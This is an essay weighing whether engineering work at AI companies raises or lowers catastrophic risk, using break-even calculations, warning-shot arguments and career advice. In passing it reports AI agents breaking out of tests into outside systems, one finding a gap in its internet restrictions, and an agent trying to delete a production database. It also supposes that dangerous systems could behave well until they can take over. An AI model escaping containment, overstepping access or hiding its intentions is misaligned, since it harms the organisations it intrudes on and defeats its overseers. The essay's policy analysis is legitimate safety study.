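The first premise assumes a lot, because failure is inevitable only if the risk stays high enough for long enough. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, a failure is 63% likely within a century and almost certain within a thousand years. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 2%.

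Cappelen and colleagues use the name Optimism for the view that this premise is false because safety can improve faster than danger grows. They doubt this view for three reasons. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires a precision that causing damage does not, much as hitting a tiny bullseye is harder than hitting the wall. Finally, even if AI helps defenders as much as attackers on average, the balance will fluctuate, and a single period that favors attackers could be enough for a catastrophe.

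These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they don't show that a failure is certain within any useful period. If human error keeps the chance of failure at 0.1% a year, the chance of a failure within 50 years is only about 5%. Engineers deciding what to build this year need to know what happens over the next few decades, when they may also find better ways to limit the danger.

The argument can still hold if its first premise is weakened, so that failure after safety work is likely rather than certain. Suppose a failure is certain without safety work and would kill 10,000 people, while a later failure, after safety work, would kill a million. The safety work reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of the later failure below 1%. If the later failure would kill all eight billion people, the chance must fall below 1 in 800,000.

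They also discuss mitigation as an objection to the second premise. Limits on an AI system's access could make its failures less harmful, as safety nets do for falls. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. Mitigation could also change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure that is sure to happen in year 10 causes 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15, the expected damage is 125 units, although the average date is the same.

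They concede that some measures could still be worthwhile. Handles on the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so the fall might do less damage overall. Many of product engineers' safeguards also increase risk in one way and reduce it in another. A backup of a customer's database makes the customer more willing to use the agent, but it also makes a deletion reversible. For an accident of that size, the second effect could easily outweigh the first.

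Cappelen and colleagues use the name Holism for the reply that the first failure isn't all that matters. One version is that a more serious accident could teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that, in their climbing analogy, if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This assumes what is in dispute, because anyone who believes people learn from accidents thinks the first fall changes the next climb. Another version is that AI's benefits could outweigh even an eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since a system powerful enough to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

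The most persuasive version of the argument for preventing smaller accidents uses the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If people can save only the village, they should, even though the first successful attack will then be a larger one. Likewise, if a catastrophic AI failure will happen regardless, preventing smaller accidents still saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such cases are complicated, but reply that the catastrophe is not certain, that an early disaster might prevent a later one, and that making AI seem safe could attract funding and make the final catastrophe happen sooner.

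So the argument depends heavily on whether an early failure would end the danger. The calculation with 10,000 deaths works only if it does. If companies recover from the failure and carry on, the world suffers those deaths and still faces the larger failure later.

Some safety measures stop companies from deploying riskier AI. When a company decides against releasing a model because of test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the tests haven't helped it take more risk, at least until it uses the results to release a stronger model. The argument that more dependable products can raise risk is a better reason to prefer safeguards that limit what AI can do than to avoid safety work altogether.

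### Fewer warning shots

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne separately argue that warning shots, limited accidents that alert people to a larger danger, could persuade them to stop developing more powerful AI. If the public won't support a ban until it sees serious harm, preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely. That would raise long-term risk if a ban is the best chance of avoiding catastrophe and the accidents would have led to a ban in time.

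A small change in the chance of a ban could outweigh a large accident. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people and make an effective ban 1 percentage point more likely, and the ban would lower the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points. Preventing the accident would save 1,000 lives but lose 4 million in expectation (0.01 × 0.05 × 8 billion). Nobody knows either probability, yet by this reasoning small changes in such guesses would decide whether to let 1,000 people die.

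In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a published reply, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. AI companies could describe a small accident as a fixable technical fault, while a very large one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until they were powerful enough to take over, and so give no warning.

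Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they do not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to put more effort into turning the accidents that do happen into effective policy. This position is much easier to defend, but it gives the coding-agent team little reason to leave a known fault alone. Sterri and Skjelbred add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it convincingly as an argument for safety.

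Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build support for a ban through anger about job losses, which companies would find harder to dismiss as a glitch. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that past unrest over automation mostly delayed it, and that workers in one country have little influence over another country's policy. They also warn that AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely. Dependable products can also increase risk in this way, because a hospital that relies on an AI system every day has a strong reason to oppose a ban.

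The incidents of 2026, in which agents broke out of tests and into outside systems, give some evidence of how people respond to warnings. The AI companies changed their own safeguards considerably. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI also halted training of its most powerful models in September after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions. Rai reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined calls for slower AI development that same month.

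The political response was weaker. A US Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on rogue agents. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Florida's attorney general was also suing OpenAI, but that case began in June, before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. None of these measures legally prevents a company from training a more powerful model.

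This is some evidence that visible failures attract attention, but not that they lead to a ban. A supporter of the warning-shot argument could answer that the incidents did too little harm. But even a much clearer warning might not be enough. Krueger points out that about 40 years of scientific consensus has not solved climate change, and that AI safety does not yet have such a consensus.

The incidents also suggest that the coding-agent team can prevent harm and still warn people. With better monitoring, Anthropic could have stopped its agents during the tests and still published what they had tried to do. If the coding-agent team catches its agent trying to delete a production database, it can block the command, keep the record and report the attempt. A near miss may persuade fewer people than a disaster would, but it spares users the loss of their data.

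## Weighing particular kinds of product work

If the coding-agent team spends a week blocking dangerous commands, it can't spend that week reducing failed runs. To choose between such tasks by their effect on long-term risk, the team has to weigh how much each one improves safety against how much it speeds up AI development.

### A break-even rule

A piece of work reduces long-term risk if

counterfactual safety gain > months of acceleration × added risk per month

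The gain is how much the work lowers the chance of catastrophe, minus any risk it adds by encouraging people to trust AI with more dangerous jobs. The acceleration is how much sooner the work makes powerful AI arrive.

Suppose, for illustration, that each month earlier that powerful AI arrives adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Work that brings it forward by one day then adds 0.1 / 30, or about 0.0033 percentage points, which is 33 in a million. If the total chance of catastrophe is 10%, the work has to remove about 1/3,000 of that risk to offset the increase.

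Now suppose that a new safeguard lowers the risk by 100 in a million but also speeds up AI development by one day, which adds about 33 in a million. If 80% of the reduction would have happened anyway, the safeguard itself lowers the risk by only 20 in a million, and the work does slightly more harm than good. But if 80% of the acceleration would also have happened anyway, the added risk falls to about 7 in a million, and the benefit is again three times the harm. As in the dispute over RLHF, replaceability changes the answer only when it affects the benefit and the harm unequally. For example, the next model might have resisted an attack without the team's help, while the revenue from the safeguard has already paid for more chips.

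If earlier progress is harmless, the right-hand side is zero and any safety gain is enough. A safeguard that lowers risk by 20 in a million but brings progress forward by one day breaks even when each month of earlier progress adds 0.06 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts that figure at 0.1 should therefore reject the work, and someone who puts it at 0.01 should accept it, even if they agree about everything the team does.

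### How much risk a month adds

Nobody has measured the added risk per month. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that researchers have put significant effort into estimating when powerful AI will arrive, but apparently much less into how the arrival date affects the risk.

The figure might even be negative. In a blog post, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) found, on a simple reading of some survey results, that faster AI progress could easily reduce people's overall exposure to the most extreme catastrophes. But it noted that different values for a few hard-to-estimate quantities could reverse this conclusion.

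*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* explains how deploying superintelligent AI sooner could reduce total risk. Waiting gives developers time to make the system safer, but it also delays any protection the system could provide against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and malicious AI. Suppose an extra month of preparation lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 points, while other threats add 0.05 points for each month of delay. Deploying a month earlier then raises total risk by 0.05 points. If the other threats add 0.15 points a month instead, deploying earlier lowers total risk.

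In the economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question whether concern for the long term is a reason to want slower technological progress. They distinguish state risk, which lasts as long as people remain at a dangerous level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new level. If the danger from AI is mostly transition risk, reaching the new level a day earlier matters only if people would have used that day to make the transition safer.

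Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios (2026), in *First look*, that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that forgoing superintelligence carries dangers too, so the choice is between different risky paths. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads that paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds its position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

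### Five tasks compared

The table uses invented figures for five projects at a company that trains frontier models. Benefits and harms are in millionths of the chance of catastrophe, and harms are calculated at 0.1 points of added risk per month. The last column gives the added risk per month at which each project would break even.

| Project | Safety gain | Days of acceleration | Cost | Net gain | Break-even risk per month |
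|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting and logging the agent's permissions | 30 | 0.2 | 7 | 23 | 0.45 points |
| Making its work easier to review | 20 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 points |
| Defending it against malicious instructions | 20 | 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 0.12 points |
| Cutting serving costs | 0 | 1 | 33 | −33 | 0 points |
| Raising success on long autonomous tasks | 5 | 2 | 67 | −62 | 0.008 points |

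Restricting and logging permissions is the easiest of these to justify. Like withholding the production password, it limits the damage from mistakes, attackers and hidden goals, so it depends less on knowing how later models will fail. A much more capable model might still find a way around it. Anthropic has applied the same idea to itself by reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and by making its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. This work still speeds up AI development somewhat, because a company can let a well-contained agent do more of its research unsupervised.

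Easier review helps safety if people use it to catch errors they would have missed. But it can also speed up research if checking the agent's work is what slows researchers down. If a researcher spends half her time checking and a better interface halves that time, she can finish a third more projects (1 / 0.75 = 1.33). If effects like this raised the acceleration from 0.3 days to a full day, the added risk would be 33 in a million and the project would no longer be worthwhile.

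Hardening the agent against malicious instructions is close to break-even on these figures. If only half the assumed safety gain carries over to much more capable systems, the gain falls from 20 to 10 and the project adds risk. One of the anonymous experts 80,000 Hours consulted expected robustness and security to become a critical part of AI safety, even though they can look like capabilities work today. Someone who shares that expectation could reasonably put the gain well above 20.

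Cutting serving costs doesn't directly improve safety, but it might make safeguards affordable. If a company can pay for a second model to check only half of its agents' actions, halving the cost would let it check them all. This produces some safety gain if the company spends the savings on monitoring. Otherwise, the effect on risk depends almost entirely on whether it is harmful for AI progress to come sooner.

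Making AI more reliable on long autonomous tasks prevents some accidents, such as incomplete database migrations, but it also does the most to help a company automate its own research. On these figures, this work reduces overall risk only if a month of acceleration adds less than 0.008 points of risk.

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. As long as earlier progress adds substantial risk, restricting permissions almost certainly ranks above raising success on long tasks, because it limits damage more and helps researchers less. If earlier progress reduces risk by 0.1 points a month, raising success on long tasks ranks first. People who agree about the pace of AI could still disagree about whether review and hardening reduce risk, because the results depend on whether people read what the agent shows them and whether today's defences transfer.

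### What the 11 experts advised

The 11 anonymous experts wrote generally about roles that advance AI capabilities. On a rough count, five were open to such roles under certain conditions, four advised against them by default, and two mostly distinguished between kinds of work. 80,000 Hours used the replies for a guide it first published in June 2023, so the replies predate today's coding agents.

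The expert who gave the most detailed reply recommended considering who would see the work and how it would affect when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, how much others invest in AI, how suddenly AI progresses later, the risk of misalignment, and alignment research. The expert was most worried about work that removes bottlenecks to AGI, especially by making large models cheaper to train, and thought that publishing such work was probably harmful overall, though not obviously. Applying machine learning to a practical problem needed less scrutiny, in the expert's view. By these criteria, an app that translates menus is a minor concern, but a coding agent that AI researchers use deserves a closer look.

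Another expert cared most about secrecy and opposed publishing capability advances, releasing models openly, showing off exciting results, and making AI companies look very profitable. By that standard, a popular product can do harm even if its engineers publish nothing, because its sales encourage competitors.

One opponent of capabilities work gave a numerical example. Suppose somebody would destroy the world with AGI five years after its invention, and a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but 10 years with one. If progress is steady, researchers can do half the work in those five years, but they need ten years before AGI for the other half. If AGI arrived a year too soon, 5% of the problem would remain unsolved when the five years ended. The expert thought few people could tell which problems need that much time, and so, as a rule of thumb, advised against advancing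 capabilities.

Other replies were more about the employee than the work. One expert thought junior staff would probably do more good by learning useful skills than harm by advancing capabilities, but was much more critical of senior jobs in fundraising or publicity. Two warned that people at these companies tend to adopt their colleagues' optimism about AI risk. Another advised employees to spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, since managers listen more to strong performers, and the rest watching what the company does and speaking up.

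Another expert valued good relations between the leading companies above almost everything else, and thought a capabilities job worthwhile if the employee could honestly reduce by about 1% one major company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. A 0.1% reduction might be too little. Benefits like these belong on the left-hand side of the break-even rule, but they come from the engineer's influence and would be much the same on any of the five projects.

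The sharpest disagreement was about what talented people should do now. One expert argued that choosing safety work over capabilities work helps in two ways, by gaining time and by speeding up alignment. The expert who favoured learning from many areas of machine learning replied, in effect, that losing a little time today is a small loss compared with the benefit of having experienced, safety-minded people in important positions later.

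### Newer advice on jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours has since updated its guide, explaining in August 2024 that events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working for frontier companies. It calls avoiding work whose primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI a "pretty reasonable" rule of thumb, but does not consider the rule decisive in every case. It guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the employer is, but that the same is not true of communications work. This supports the high ranking of access limits, at least where they also protect the models.

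The guide also challenges the break-even rule's use of replaceability, which it considers usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It adds that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if somebody else will do it.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) describes an "all-hands-on-deck situation" in which transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years. This is a reason to treat work on AI risk as more urgent, but it gives no new reason to take an ordinary product job at a frontier company. The announcement also argues that a person's fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, which should encourage product engineers who are thinking of moving to safety work.

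Current staff at these companies get different advice. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells them, including engineers, that they have rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon. Its examples include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments, and Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute.

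A podcast guest whose views Reed summarises also wants safety specialists to move into government and AI progress to slow down now. He doubts that a pause would halt economic growth, because people have not come close to fully adopting current models, an unused potential he calls a "product overhang". If he is right, product engineers could keep finding uses for existing models while companies held back new ones. As long as the pause held, the money from this work would not fund a faster race.

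### Opposition to safety jobs

Some critics oppose even safety work at frontier companies. Remmelt (2024) gives four reasons in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*:

1. Safety researchers can't keep up while other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world.
2. Safety techniques help companies build and sell more capable products, and research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them.
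3. Under competitive pressure, managers can order staff to do work they never signed up for, and working long hours among well-paid colleagues distorts people's judgement.
4. Visible safety work helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

The first reason would make safety research useless, but not harmful. The others could make it harmful if the money and trust it brings the company outweigh any real improvement in safety. Those other reasons apply at least as strongly to product engineers, whose work brings in money more directly.

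Before revising its guide, 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, even in non-safety roles.

One commenter argued that if a worried researcher refuses a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. The company will then have fewer people arguing for caution, and colleagues' beliefs tend to converge over time. The commenter thought this probably justified taking even capabilities jobs. Engineers may see more of what a company is building than its safety staff do, and colleagues will find an engineer's concerns harder to dismiss than those of a safety specialist, whose job is to raise them.

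This is a good argument for having some worried people on product teams. But the two experts' warning about adopting colleagues' optimism suggests that an engineer who joins to change views at the company may come to share them.

Remmelt thinks that treating the choice as individual overlooks its effect on other people. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations publicly stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that they considered the work harmful. He also wanted employees to blow the whistle on present harms, such as the use of illegally collected training data. The commenter answered that there was nothing to blow the whistle on yet, because current models were not an existential danger. That answer is less reassuring now that agents have broken into other organisations' systems, although those incidents were far from existential.

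### Employers and applications

The same project can have different effects at different companies. At the hospital-scheduling firm that runs a freely available model, raising success on long tasks hardly speeds up frontier research, so even a tiny safety gain would outweigh that harm. But the firm can't apply its safeguards to the most dangerous models. Moving there mainly lets an engineer avoid doing harm, while restricting permissions at a frontier company may prevent harm that would otherwise occur.

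An employer can also change what its engineers do. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, because the company thought its exposure was growing faster than its ability to protect itself. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent ten weeks on the effort, they contributed about 29 years of work.

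Under the break-even rule, the pause on features could matter as much as the security work. Suppose the features would have brought powerful AI forward by two days and the security work brought it forward by half a day. Switching then delayed powerful AI by a day and a half relative to building the features. At 0.1 percentage points a month, that delay reduced risk by 50 in a million, before counting any safety gain. The actual delay may have been shorter, because reliability keeps customers and better security lets a company run more agents.

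Despite 29 years of work, the effort also had a serious gap. It missed evaluations, above all the partner-run ones in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems, and so did little to reduce the danger there.

Still, the engineers who were building features in March were doing security work in April at the same company. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic likewise expects many of its safety goals to need large efforts across many departments. This supports the view that it matters whether an engineer trusts the company's leaders. It also supports Remmelt's third point, because managers who can move 150 people from products to security can move them back when a competitor gets ahead.

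The application also matters because some applications could help society deal with catastrophic risks. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, argues for speeding these up. Its examples include forecasting tools, automated negotiation, treaty verification, automated safety research, and systems that detect dangerous pathogens. Product engineers could help by building interfaces and removing other barriers, so that people can use a tool as soon as models are capable enough.

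They think extra work could bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only a few weeks or months, because market demand already drives their development, but could bring some others forward by many months or even years. That could be enough to change the order in which dangerous and protective capabilities appear. Suppose AI makes it easy to design a new virus in month 10, and a system that would detect the virus is due in month 12. Speeding up all of AI by a month leaves the same two-month gap, but speeding up just the detection system by three months would have it ready in month 9, before the virus is easy to design.

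This is a stronger case for product work than those based on ordinary coding agents, because the product itself reduces the risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this kind of work now. They also accept that improving a model for one task can improve it at others, and that some coordination tools could help small groups seize and keep power. An engineer who builds a negotiation tool still has to consider who will use it, as Critch advises for safety research.
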